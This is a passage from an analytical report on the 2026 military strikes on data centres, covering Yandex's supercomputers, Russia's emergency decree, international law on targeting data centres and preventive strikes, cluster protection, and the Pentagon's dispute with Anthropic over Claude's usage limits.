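| In service since | June 2021 | June 2021 | December 2020 |
| Speed in the Linpack test (quadrillion FLOP/s) | 21.53 | 16.02 | 12.81 |
| World rank, November 2021 | 19 | 36 | 40 |
| World rank, June 2026 | 101 | 134 | 161 |

Linpack, the test behind the Top500 ranking of supercomputers, measures speed in a more precise number format than the one common in AI training, so these speeds cannot be compared with those in the earlier worked example. The number of chips allows a better comparison. Chervonenkis has 199 servers connected by 800-gigabit-per-second links, according to Yandex's announcement of November 2021, which the website Sdelano u Nas reposted. If each server holds eight A100s, a common arrangement, it has about 1,600. Assuming the same speed per chip, all three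 machines together have roughly 3,700 chips in about 470 servers.

Yandex's machines have the same basic design as a frontier cluster, but they are tiny by the standards of 2026. The cluster in the worked example has 27 times as many chips, and each chip is faster. Yandex's machines still matter a great deal in Russia. T-invariant, an independent Russian science outlet, calls one of them, Chervonenkis, the country's most powerful publicly disclosed supercomputer.

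Their fall in the rankings is partly due to sanctions. NVIDIA suspended deliveries to Russia soon after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Unofficial imports continued, but an analyst quoted by the Russian agency Prime in 2023 said they could not supply the volume companies needed. The analyst added that the chips came without support, updates or guarantees. Yandex can no longer upgrade Chervonenkis, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers*.

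### Did the machines survive?

For more than two weeks Yandex said nothing about the condition of the machines. Tom's Hardware thought they were unlikely to have survived, given the size of the fire at Sasovo. All four computing specialists interviewed by T-invariant were convinced that the strikes had seriously damaged Yandex's computing capacity. Meduza republished the T-invariant article, which explains their reasoning, as *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026).

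Yandex cools its servers with outside air, which fans draw through filters and past the racks. During a fire, that air carries soot. Soot contains carbon, which conducts electricity, so a few particles can short-circuit the closely spaced conductors on a circuit board. Combustion products can also corrode the metal. A fire can therefore ruin servers in parts of the building that the flames never reach. Liquid-cooled parts are better protected, but the specialists doubted that Yandex had finished installing them. Cleaning the servers could take up to half a year and replacing the A100s could take years, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (2026), which summarises the same article.

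Several facts support this account. Puzyrevskiy, the cloud division's technology chief, says outdoor air cools the racks at its new Vladimir site year-round. According to CNews, the company was only beginning to add liquid cooling to its existing sites in June 2026. The loss of cloud data shows that the attacks destroyed some equipment.

But the specialists inferred the damage from how the buildings work. Soot would have harmed the supercomputers only if it got through the filters and into their halls while the fans were still running, and the power failure at Sasovo may have stopped the fans early. The fire there affected only part of the infrastructure, according to Vedomosti. UA.News reported widespread short circuits as a fact, but T-invariant wrote only that soot may have reached the electronics.

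Yandex first commented on the machines on 26 October. It said all three were undamaged, and that it had already removed them from their old locations and was setting them up at new ones. It also said they would continue to serve its apps and train its language models, but not when they would restart.

The evidence for Yandex's account is its own statement, made three days before it published its quarterly results, when it had an obvious interest in reassuring customers and investors. But many of its employees would know if the statement was false, and moving hundreds of servers to new sites makes little sense unless most of them work. The two accounts may also both be true. If soot reached the machines but they passed their tests after cleaning, Yandex could call them undamaged and the specialists would still have been right about the danger.

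It seems likely that most of the chips survived, but there is no good evidence that they are training models again. On 30 November The Insider's *Минцифры предложило предоставить VK и «Яндексу» отсрочку по уплате налогов* still relied on the October statement. Two days later Yandex held a broadcast about its recovery, and Vedomosti's account of it covers file storage, the cloud, payments and taxis but not the supercomputers. CNews noted the same day that the scale of the damage had never been officially disclosed.

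### What Yandex lost if it is right

If Yandex is right, it lost its buildings and some time in the strikes but kept its chips. The machines at Sasovo stopped on 8 October. If they were still not running on 2 December, the company had lost eight weeks of computing there. That is a serious interruption, but replacing the chips might take years.

The move was feasible partly because the clusters were small. Even if each of the 470 servers drew 10.2 kilowatts, as an H100 server can, they would need less than 5 megawatts. Many ordinary data centres can supply that, and Yandex's new site near Vladimir has more than 40 megawatts. The owner of a frontier cluster could unplug its servers just as easily but would have nowhere to put them. New Carlisle's hardware alone could use up the electrical capacity of Russia's entire commercial data-centre market, which is between 500 and 1,000 megawatts according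 to two estimates in Vedomosti's *Владельцев ЦОДов обязали за 10 дней зарезервировать 10% мощностей* (2026).

Small machines are also easier to hide, because a 5-megawatt load in an existing building stands out less in satellite pictures than a new gigawatt campus does. Yandex was open about its data centres before the strikes, and in September employees at Sasovo showed off the equipment and named the town. On the day of the first strike the company removed the locations of its data centres in four regions from its own map service, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Bulgarian site Vesti. Yandex has not said where the supercomputers went.

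Yandex could also separate the machines without making them slower, which would be harder with a single large cluster. According to CNews, a source close to the company told the Russian edition of Forbes that the machines are three independent systems rather than one large cluster. A single strike at Sasovo stopped two of them. If each is now at a different site, one strike can stop only one.

If the specialists had been right about the damage, sanctions would have made it far worse. An American developer could replace 3,700 old chips with a modest order, but Yandex would have to find them on the unofficial market or switch to Chinese hardware, so it had good reason to rescue even machines more than five years old. For the same reason, Ukraine can do more lasting harm by destroying chips in Russia than by destroying the building that houses them.

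### Russia's emergency decree

On 2 November President Putin signed a decree that gave owners of private data centres ten days to reserve 10% of their floor space and capacity for the state. They can keep using the reserve until a government subcommission orders them to hand it over, which they must do within 24 hours. The subcommission also caps the price. State and municipal bodies, institutions and certain state-owned enterprises are exempt, but companies in which the state merely holds shares are not listed as exempt. The reserve is meant for websites and services on an official list that must stay available during attacks and internet shutdowns.

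The reserve comes to between 7,000 and 8,600 racks and 50 to 100 megawatts, based on two estimates of the market's size. The industry doubts that it can deliver this. Commercial data centres are mostly full, and their trade association, which the government had not consulted, asked how operators were supposed to take capacity from existing customers. Timofei Voronin, a researcher at Moscow State University, told Vedomosti that handing over working capacity within 24 hours would be technically difficult because installing, connecting and testing servers takes from several days to several weeks.

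The reserve also suits websites better than AI training, because a tenth of the space in each of many buildings does not make a training cluster. The order was easy for the government to issue, because it has jurisdiction over every data centre in the country, but the order does not supply the chips Russia lacks.

Foreign data centres could in principle provide them. The decree allows the temporary use of computing capacity abroad, but only if the subcommission approves and the FSB, Russia's security service, agrees. TechRadar's *Putin says Russian companies can now use foreign data centers* describes the permission as a major shift for a country that has tried to become digitally independent. The ban on storing Russians' personal data abroad remains in force, according to CNews' *Путин обязал частные ЦОДы резервировать 10% мощностей для экстренных нужд* (2026). Online retailers had asked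 for an exemption from the ban until March 2028 at the latest.

In late November the digital ministry also proposed letting Yandex and VK pay their 2027 profit tax and social contributions a year late, so that they could repair and better protect their data centres. Interfax's *VK и "Яндекс" после атак на ЦОДы могут получить отсрочку* puts the bills at about 97 billion roubles for Yandex and 13 billion for VK. The deferral would free up cash for buildings and equipment, but NVIDIA would still not sell the companies chips.

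## Whether a data centre may lawfully be attacked

Two bodies of international law apply to an attack on a data centre. The UN Charter governs whether a state may use force against another state. The law of armed conflict, or international humanitarian law, governs what each side may strike once they are fighting. It binds aggressor and victim equally, so Ukraine may not strike a wider range of targets than Russia may, although Russia started the war.

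The strikes of 2026 took place during wars, and lawyers have mostly judged them under the law of armed conflict. The UN Charter matters most to a state considering a strike on a rival's training cluster in peacetime.

### The definition of a military objective

An attacker may aim only at military objectives. Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, defines these by two conditions. The object must make "an effective contribution to military action" through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or disabling it must offer "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances of the time. An object that fails either condition is civilian. Russia and Ukraine are parties to the treaty. Iran, Israel and the United States are not, but the same definition binds them as customary law, according to *Iranian Attacks on the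 Amazon Data Centers*, a March 2026 legal analysis from Just Security.

For a commercial data centre, the first part usually depends on use (what the building does now) or purpose (what the enemy intends to do with it). Schmitt (2026) explains in *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* that the contribution need not be direct or indispensable, but it must be real, and it must help the armed forces rather than the economy or the government in general. An attacker who relies on purpose needs reliable evidence that the enemy will put the building to military use, not just that it could.

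The advantage in the second part must also be military. Schmitt rejects the idea that pressuring the enemy to negotiate is enough, although the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission came close to endorsing it. A data centre becomes civilian again when its military use ends and there is no good reason to expect it to resume. The prevailing view is that an attacker in doubt about a data centre's status must treat it as civilian.

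An attack on each building needs its own justification. In July 2026 Ukraine struck warehouses of the Russian online retailer Wildberries, which President Zelensky said supplied parts for drones. *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law*, published by the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point, points out that the warehouses have only a shareholder in common, so evidence about one does not justify an attack on another. By the same reasoning, proof that the Russian army used Yandex's data centre at Sasovo would not have made the company's data centres at Kaluga and Vladimir lawful targets.

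### What the attackers claimed

Iran said it aimed to identify the role of Amazon's data centres in supporting enemy forces. That aim does not legally justify an attack, because an attacker must establish what a building does before striking it. Iran could have argued instead that it already knew of a military use. Amazon's contracts with the American armed forces would not prove such a use, because the particular building attacked must serve those forces. American rules normally require contractors to keep military data in the United States or on military premises. Just Security finds it more plausible that a military would use the Gulf sites to run AI, because nearby computers respond faster, but knows of no public evidence that any military did.

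If no armed force was using the sites or about to use them, the strikes were unlawful. Iran may have had secret intelligence, and the legality of an attack depends on what the attacker reasonably believed at the time, not on what it published. But Iran said it attacked the buildings to find out what they did, so it probably did not already know.

Russia's defence ministry made more specific claims. It said that two data centres in Kyiv processed and transmitted information for the Ukrainian army and that Ukrainian military intelligence used a Datagroup site, according to *Russia Strikes Data Centers to Cripple Digital Backbone of Ukraine’s Military Command* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Either use would satisfy the first part of the definition. Tom's Hardware's *Russia bombs Ukrainian data centers in latest escalation* reports that Ukraine's foreign minister called the sites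 civilian and said that they carried warnings of missile and drone attacks. It also says that a strike on a data centre in central Kyiv killed four people in the area.

Russia has offered no public evidence that would settle the matter. A retired Russian colonel, Rustem Klupov, told Sputnik that such strikes disrupt military command, cut links to radio and television, and would affect Ukraine's approach to negotiations. Of these effects, only the disruption of military command is a lawful reason for a strike. Klupov does not speak for the ministry, but his account explains a campaign against at least eight companies better than a search for particular military servers would.

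Ukraine's strikes on Yandex were meant to disrupt military planning and communications, according to a Politico report relayed in Fakti.bg's *Data Center Strikes*. That would be a lawful aim if the three sites supported such work. But an unnamed senior official told Politico that Ukraine wanted to show Russia that "both sides can play in this game". Zelensky also said the strikes had made social networks less "toxic", after users noticed fewer automated pro-Russian accounts. Independent researchers found no evidence that the strikes had this effect, and such an effect would not help Ukraine's legal case. Kubo Mačák, a specialist in the law of war, says that hosting bots or propaganda does not by itself make a data centre a military target, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex data centers caused disruptions in Russia*.

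*Data Centers as Military Objectives* (Milanovic and Schmitt, 2026) examines both countries' justifications. The pro-Russian outlet ANNA News, which has an interest in stressing criticism of Ukraine, reports that Milanovic and Schmitt think Ukraine's strikes may have been unlawful because Ukraine had not shown that the sites served military ends. The point is sound, and it applies equally to Russia's claims about Kyiv. Joseph Jarnacki of RUSI goes further and considers the attacks likely violations.

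### Mixed uses and civilian harm

Many data centres serve soldiers and civilians at once. Lawyers often call them "dual-use", which is not a legal category. As Schmitt notes, a power plant that supplies a command post is a military objective even if nearly all its electricity goes to civilians. On a campus with several buildings, only those in military use are military objectives. Most lawyers treat a single building as one object, so one military tenant can make the whole building a military objective. Schmitt belongs to a minority who think the rest of the building stays civilian if the attacker can hit only the military part.

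The rule of proportionality requires an attacker to call off a strike, even on a military objective, if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be "excessive" compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Judges of the International Criminal Court relied on this rule in 2024 when they issued arrest warrants for two senior Russian officials over missile strikes on Ukraine's electricity system. According to AM 590 The Answer's *Here's what international law says about striking energy facilities in war*, the judges found reasonable grounds to believe that the strikes had targeted civilian objects and that, where a site might have been a military objective, the expected civilian harm was clearly excessive.

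States disagree about whether the proportionality calculation should include civilian servers in a building that also houses military ones. The United States and Israel leave them out because they regard an indivisible building as entirely military. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) includes them. The choice matters a great deal when the weapon is a drone or missile, because fire can spread from the military tenant's racks to the civilian servers.

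On either view, an attacker must count foreseeable deaths, injuries and physical damage outside the building, but not mere inconvenience. Just Security gives the example of people in Dubai who cannot reach their bank accounts, which counts only if it leads to physical harm such as severe hunger. It is unsettled whether a loss of service can ever count by itself. The Yandex outage affected taxis and shops, which probably does not count. It also affected a glucose-monitoring service, which could count heavily if patients were harmed and Ukraine could have foreseen it. An attacker seldom knows what services a building hosts, because operators do not publish this. Smoke is easier to foresee, but *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026), by CEOBS, a group that studies pollution in war, says little is known about the risk to people living nearby. It cites a conservative count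 of 27 attacks on data centres by 17 October 2026.

If the military tenant has copies of its data elsewhere, destroying one building gives the attacker little military advantage, so a given amount of civilian harm is more likely to be excessive by comparison. The Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026), by Ronald Alcala and Hitoshi Nasu, suggests that with enough copies there may be no definite military advantage at all, in which case the building is not a lawful target.

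The attacker must also take all feasible precautions. It must verify the target and consider other weapons, times and targets that would achieve the same result with less harm. If a cyber operation could cut off the military tenant without disrupting a neighbouring bank, the attacker would have to prefer it under the ICRC's approach.

The defender must also do what is feasible to protect civilians under its control from attack. Just Security describes several ways to do this with data centres. A military can build its own, as South Korea did, and when North Korea attacked that centre, civilian data was unaffected. It can rent separate buildings or the self-contained modules that Amazon makes for the American defence department. If it has to share, it can at least avoid buildings that host banks or hospitals. The duty extends only to what is practicable, and Israel has argued that the large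 cloud companies offer capabilities that a state's own data centres cannot match.

Much of the work of protecting civilians has to happen before a war, since a state cannot move a data centre once an attack is under way. Klonowska and Schmitt (2026), in *Data Centers at War*, stress that peacetime decisions about location and protection may determine the risk to civilians later. Russia's emergency decree could increase that risk if any of the services that the state places in private data centres supports the armed forces, because a commercial building would then have a military use. Even if the defender fails to separate military from civilian uses, the attacker must still comply with the rules on proportionality and precautions.

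### Data, the war economy and retaliation

Lawyers disagree about whether data is an "object". The Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium* (2024) observes that the protocol defines civilian objects only as those that are not military objectives, which does not settle whether something intangible can be an object. Israel has said that only tangible things count, while France extends protection to civilian data such as bank and medical records. The dispute matters most for cyberattacks, because if data is not an object, a state could erase a bank's records without attacking a civilian object. In a drone strike the building is an object either way, but the dispute affects how much harm the attacker must count. Amazon customers in Bahrain and some Yandex customers permanently lost data. On Israel's view, the destroyed servers might count as harm but the data on them would not, even though the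 data may have been worth far more.

The United States claims a right to attack "war-sustaining" objects, such as oil for export, because the revenue keeps the enemy fighting, but most states and scholars reject this. Schmitt argues that the link between revenue and the fighting is too indirect and uncertain, and that almost every productive business would qualify as a military objective. Some of Yandex's taxes, for example, may pay for the war, but the same is true of any large Russian employer. A data centre that does work for the army can qualify because of that use, regardless of what it earns.

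The official who said that both sides could play was describing retaliation. The law recognises a narrow form of it, the reprisal, in which a state breaks a rule to make its enemy stop breaking the law. Article 52(1) of the protocol, which binds both Russia and Ukraine, forbids reprisals against civilian objects. Russia's earlier strikes therefore could not make Yandex's data centres lawful targets if they were civilian. If they were military objectives, Ukraine did not need retaliation as a justification, and a wish for revenge would not have made the strikes unlawful.

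Iran is not a party to the protocol, and the United States disputes that customary law bans all such reprisals. Even where reprisals are not banned, the victim must first demand that the violations stop, give a warning and exhaust other means. Its response must be proportionate, ordered at a very senior level and directed only against the state responsible. In July Iran described its claimed strike on Amazon in Bahrain as a response to American attacks on an unfinished nuclear plant. Even if those attacks were illegal, Bahrain had not carried them out, and a strike on the building would still be a strike on Bahraini territory, despite its American ownership.

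### The rules applied to three sites

A data centre that runs an army's targeting software makes an effective contribution to military action through its present use, and disabling it would normally give a definite military advantage. It would then be a military objective, even if a private company owns it and most of its customers are civilians. The attacker must still weigh the harm to those civilians and rely on recent intelligence, because the building becomes a civilian object again if the army has moved the software elsewhere and has no plans to return.

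A cluster that is training a civilian model with possible military uses is much harder to justify as a target. It does nothing for the armed forces now, so the attacker would have to rely on its purpose, meaning its intended future use. On Schmitt's account, that requires evidence that the enemy intends to use the cluster for military work, such as an order to train a targeting model there next month. The possibility that the model could someday help an army is not evidence of that intent, because nearly every capable model could. Just Security adds that a data centre is not a target merely because it trained a model that the military now uses. Attacking the data centre does not stop the model once it runs elsewhere.

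Alcala and Nasu take a wider view of purpose, arguing that a data centre may qualify as a military objective before any military use, and that a contract for military use, or servers with exceptional processing power, can be sufficient evidence. They also warn against presuming that such sites are targets and insist on a definite military advantage. But exceptional processing power defines a frontier cluster, so their approach could expose every such cluster in a country at war to attack. Schmitt's reading is more convincing, because a test based on what a machine could do would leave little distinction between civilian and military computing.

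The last site is a single building that hosts a bank and one small military tenant. Whether it may lawfully be attacked depends on what the tenant does. If the tenant plans operations there, the building is a military objective on the majority view, however little of it the tenant uses. If the tenant stores only personnel records, the contribution to military action may be too weak for the building to qualify. In a real borderline case, a strike on 11 March 2026 hit a data centre in Tehran linked to Bank Sepah that held salary data for the Revolutionary Guard, according to CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*. Paying soldiers helps sustain an army, but losing payroll data would be unlikely to stop a missile launch, and destroying it would bring almost no military advantage if a copy existed elsewhere.

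If the building qualifies as a military objective, proportionality protects the bank's customers less than one might expect. Under the American approach, neither damage to the bank's servers nor the interruption of payments weighs against the strike. The ICRC would count the damage to the servers, which could be enough to forbid the strike if the tenant being targeted is of minor military importance.

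### A preventive strike in peacetime

A state that attacked a rival's cluster in peacetime would start an armed conflict, so all the rules above would apply. But it would first need a right to use force, because Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids the threat or use of force against another state. The main exceptions are authorisation by the Security Council, where five members have a veto, and self-defence under Article 51 "if an armed attack occurs".

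The ban on threats also affects deterrence. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that threatening force is unlawful if using it in the same circumstances would be. Not all sabotage amounts to force. Malware that wrecks a cooling plant probably does, since its effects resemble those of a bomb. Quietly corrupting a training run could violate the other state's sovereignty but is probably not a use of force.

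Many states accept that self-defence may begin shortly before an attack arrives. The classic test comes from the American secretary of state Daniel Webster, after British forces destroyed the steamboat *Caroline* in 1837. The need to act had to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

An expected advantage in AI fits this test poorly. Having a better model is not an armed attack, even if it would strengthen an army, just as building a better bomber is not. Between the training run and any attack, the rival would have to finish the model, find that it had the feared abilities, build it into weapons or military plans, and decide to strike. Satellite pictures show none of these steps, so outsiders would have to guess at each one. The attacking state would also have to show that nothing short of force would work and that bombing the site would prevent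 the rival's attack, which is doubtful if the developer keeps copies of the weights elsewhere.

Israel's 1981 bombing of Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor, is a close precedent. Israel argued that Iraq would use the reactor to make bombs for use against Israel. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter. A reactor suspected of serving a weapons programme was a more definite danger than a cluster training a general-purpose model.

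The best opposing argument is that the time left before an attack is the wrong measure of imminence. Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed in 2012 that a state should also consider how likely and how large the attack is, and whether there will be another chance to stop it. The British government endorsed similar factors in 2017. Suppose a rival plans to use a new model to disable another country's nuclear forces. Once training ends, the rival can copy the weights to many sites within hours, and no strike could then reach them all. The victim's last chance to defend itself would be in the final weeks of training, and if the law made it wait for the attack, it could no longer use its right of self-defence.

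This argument is strong if the victim has good evidence of the plan. But Bethlehem was writing about armed groups such as terrorist organisations, and his factors help judge when a state may act against an attack that someone is preparing. They do not make a growing capability count as an attack. If they did, two states racing to build the same model could each claim a right to bomb the other's cluster first. A state considering a strike would therefore need intelligence about its rival's intentions, which are much harder to observe than its data centres.

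## Defending clusters, and what armed forces draw from them

International law did not prevent the attacks of 2026, and the data centres had little other protection against air attack. Owners and governments are now considering five kinds of protection against drones and missiles.

| Protection | What it can stop | What gets past it | Cost | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air defence | Drones and missiles | Salvos too large for the defenders | High, and continuing | None |
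| Nets, screens and jamming | Light drones, fragments, aerial reconnaissance | Missiles, and drones that need no radio signal | Low | Slight, if air can still reach the cooling plant |
| Hardened construction | Blast and fragments from a near miss | A direct hit by a heavy warhead | Moderate | Slight |
| Underground site | Drones and most missiles | Strikes on cooling and power equipment at the surface | Very high | Slight, but heat is harder to remove |
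| Dispersal | The loss of everything in one strike | Repeated strikes | High, because each site needs its own plant | Large, unless the chips exchange results less often |

### What a drone costs, and what it costs to stop one

Most public estimates put an Iranian Shahed drone at $20,000 to $50,000 and an interceptor for the American Patriot air defence system at about $4 million. Stargate UAE's first gigawatt costs $30 billion. That sum would buy about 860,000 drones at $35,000 each, or 7,500 Patriot interceptors.

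A Patriot interceptor is worth its $4 million price whenever it prevents more than that in damage, even if it costs over 100 times as much as the drone it destroys. The $150 million in credits that Amazon reportedly gave its Gulf customers by the end of April would have bought 37 of them. If an attacker sends 100 drones for $3.5 million and the defender fires one Patriot at each, the defender spends $400 million, or a little over 1% of the price of the campus. Cheaper weapons can also bring down slow drones, and Ukraine uses interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars each.

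Supply is a bigger problem than price, because an air-defence battery that guards a data centre is not guarding a city or an oil terminal. The defence also has to be nearly perfect. If it has a 95% chance of stopping each drone, it has only a 36% chance of stopping all the drones in a group of twenty, and such a group costs the attacker $700,000. At 99% per drone, the chance of stopping all twenty rises to 82%. Russian air defences shot down 126 drones over the Leningrad region on the night of the attack on VK, but others hit the data centre.

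A single drone that gets through the defences may be enough to disable a data centre, because data centres depend on exposed chillers, generators and gas turbines, as Kahn (2026) notes in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*.

### Nets, concrete and Russia's guidelines

Owners can take some protective measures without military help. Peter Judge of the Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, suggested to Stokel-Walker that operators put screens around generators and ventilation units and hang nets to obstruct aerial reconnaissance. Radar, cameras and radio sensors can give warning of a drone. Stopping it is harder, because aviation law generally forbids companies to jam or shoot down drones without official permission, and some newer drones have no radio control signal to jam.

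In October 2026 a task force at Russia's digital ministry approved guidelines for all data centres in the country, whether planned, under construction or in use. According to Kommersant, they sort critical sites into three classes:

- K1, strategic sites whose loss could disrupt key state functions for an hour or more;
- K2, sites that support important regional or industry systems, where a disruption could last four hours or more;
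- K3, corporate data centres whose loss would seriously hurt particular organisations but not the state at large.

The guidelines favour bunkers or other underground sites for K1, solid buildings above ground for K2 and ordinary buildings for K3. They also consider the distance to the border, airfields, energy facilities and transport hubs, as the Russian technology site iXBT reports. Under the guidelines, existing sites should be made harder to see from the air. Server halls, cooling and power supplies should withstand blast and fragments, and critical services should have a backup elsewhere.

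These classes depend on how much disruption an outage would cause, which makes them a poor fit for training clusters. Halting a training run doesn't interrupt any public service, so Yandex's supercomputers would probably fall into K3 if they had a building to themselves, even though they contain some of the hardest-to-replace chips in Russia.

Roman Chustuzian, an investment director at the Russian firm KAMA FLOW, estimated that protective measures (nets, sensors and spare connections) would raise the cost of a site by 5 to 10%, according to TechRadar's *Russland ønsker å kamuflere datasentre for å beskytte dem mot bombing*. This is the figure usually given for the added cost, but it does not come from the ministry. Other industry sources expect the price of data-centre services to rise by a similar amount. Neither estimate seems to include the cost of moving a site underground. CNews reports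 that experts expect the work to take six months to a year.

Chustuzian compares this cost with a loss of 87% of a site's value, but does not explain how he reached that figure. If he is right, protection pays for itself when it lowers the chance of such a loss by roughly 6 to 11 percentage points over the life of the site. A reduction that large is plausible within range of Ukrainian drones and much less so in the American Midwest. At 5 to 10%, protecting a $30 billion campus would cost $1.5 billion to $3 billion. MiroHost's solution of doubling its capacity would cost the campus owner another $30 billion.

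Some experts doubt that hardening is worthwhile. Philip Wray of the insurer MSIG USA says in CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) that little can be done to protect data centres, which are in effect giant warehouses, against bombs and drones. Olshansky, MiroHost's president, says that no fire-suppression system is designed for a direct hit and that burying a data centre deep underground is hardly realistic. He would rather have two copies than one well-protected copy. A frontier developer can keep a second copy of its weights and code, but it can seldom afford a second cluster.

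American proposals are less specific than Russia's guidelines. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the National Security Council under President Biden, has suggested that building more data centres in the Middle East may require missile defence for them. The UAE's revised plan for its AI campus already includes missile defence. Zachary Kallenborn of King's College London, who had spoken to officials in many countries for a study of critical infrastructure, told Kahn that "basically no one" was thinking about the risks systematically.

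### Depth and distance

A state with modest forces can damage an unprotected data centre because it does not need to destroy much. A long-range drone carries a warhead of tens of kilograms, which is enough to wreck a chiller or a transformer and start a fire, but not to reach a facility buried under a mountain. When the United States attacked Iran's underground uranium enrichment plant at Fordow in June 2025, it used B-2 bombers and 30,000-pound bombs, which no other country has.

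A weaker state could still interrupt a buried cluster by hitting its cooling and power equipment at the surface. But the chips, the most expensive part of the site, would survive, and the owner would have to replace only pumps and transformers. For a country that cannot import AI chips, protecting them may be the best reason to build underground.

Distance protects a cluster by reducing the number of states that can reach it. Ukraine can hit Yandex with drones, and Iran can hit Bahrain. An attack across an ocean requires long-range bombers, submarines or intercontinental missiles, which few states have, and gives the defender more time to react. Training clusters can benefit from distance more than most data centres because they do not need to be near their users. They can be built wherever there is enough power, provided each cluster's chips stay together. Connor Martin of the Council on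 Foreign Relations notes that large countries such as the United States and China have more room to build far from likely conflicts.

Russia is large too, but most of its industry is in the west, within reach of Ukraine. Kommersant reported in 2023 that companies had begun moving data beyond the Urals after drones hit Moscow's business district. Cloud providers said demand in Yekaterinburg and Novosibirsk had risen by 20 to 30% in a year. Even Siberia is not entirely safe, because in June 2025 Ukraine attacked air bases there with small drones that its agents had brought close by lorry.

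### The Pentagon as a customer

Armed forces also depend on commercial data centres. The Pentagon buys cloud services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle through the $9 billion Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability. Kahn writes that this programme runs on the same commercial infrastructure as banks and ride-hailing apps. The same companies serve both, but not necessarily from the same buildings, because American rules restrict where contractors may keep military data. An attacker would probably have to strike the United States itself or a military base to be sure of hitting such data. Amazon has a separate cloud for government work, GovCloud. Anthropic's cybersecurity model Claude Mythos 5.2 became available there to vetted public-sector teams on 1 December 2026, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026).

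American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's ordinary Claude models since 2024, and the Pentagon has had a dedicated version, Claude Gov, since March 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists both facts as undisputed. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. A federal appeals court wrote in April 2026 that the Pentagon had used Claude "in connection with various military operations", as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

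Claude's role in the Iran war is less certain. Kahn cites reports from several news organisations that the military used it during the strikes to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles. Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites a CNBC report that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in Iran even after its talks with the company had collapsed. This is plausible because Claude was still in military systems when the war began, but press reports are the only source for what it did there and whether commanders acted on its output.

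### The dispute with Anthropic

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for such warfare and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly how the Pentagon used the model.

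On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he would either declare it a supply chain risk, a label normally used for firms tied to foreign adversaries, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The act lets the government direct private companies' production. Judge Rita Lin of the California court later pointed out that these threats are hard to reconcile, since one implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the other that it is essential to it.

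Anthropic refused. On 27 February, an hour before the deadline and a day before the war with Iran began, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to Boise State Public Radio's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). In March, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the Pentagon allowed itself up to 180 days to remove Claude.

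Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. In August Lin struck one down as illegal retaliation for the company's public criticism. In September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the opinion. The majority held that the law covers any supplier that could manipulate a product to deny its function, even with good intentions. Anthropic argued that it had no "kill switch". The majority answered that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber".

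An army with a copy of a model's weights can keep running that model whatever happens to the supplier, but it needs the supplier's training cluster and goodwill to get the next one.

Supporters of the Pentagon consider that dependence intolerable. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses of a mission-critical system. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the law targeted deliberate subversion rather than a contractor that openly enforces its terms. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

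By the time the appeals court ruled, the Pentagon had almost finished replacing Claude. Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge, said on 10 September that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He called relying on a single model a mistake. He also said troops preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT, although he had an obvious interest in saying so.

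The litigation continues. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Michael still called the company a supply chain risk and said the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities".

So far the Pentagon has been able to drop Anthropic but not to change its terms. Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars in business. It still raised $81.3 billion in November in the largest stock market listing ever, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts forbid mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on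 Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If that is accurate, the Pentagon accepted terms from OpenAI close to those it had refused from Anthropic, though the exact wording may matter a great deal.

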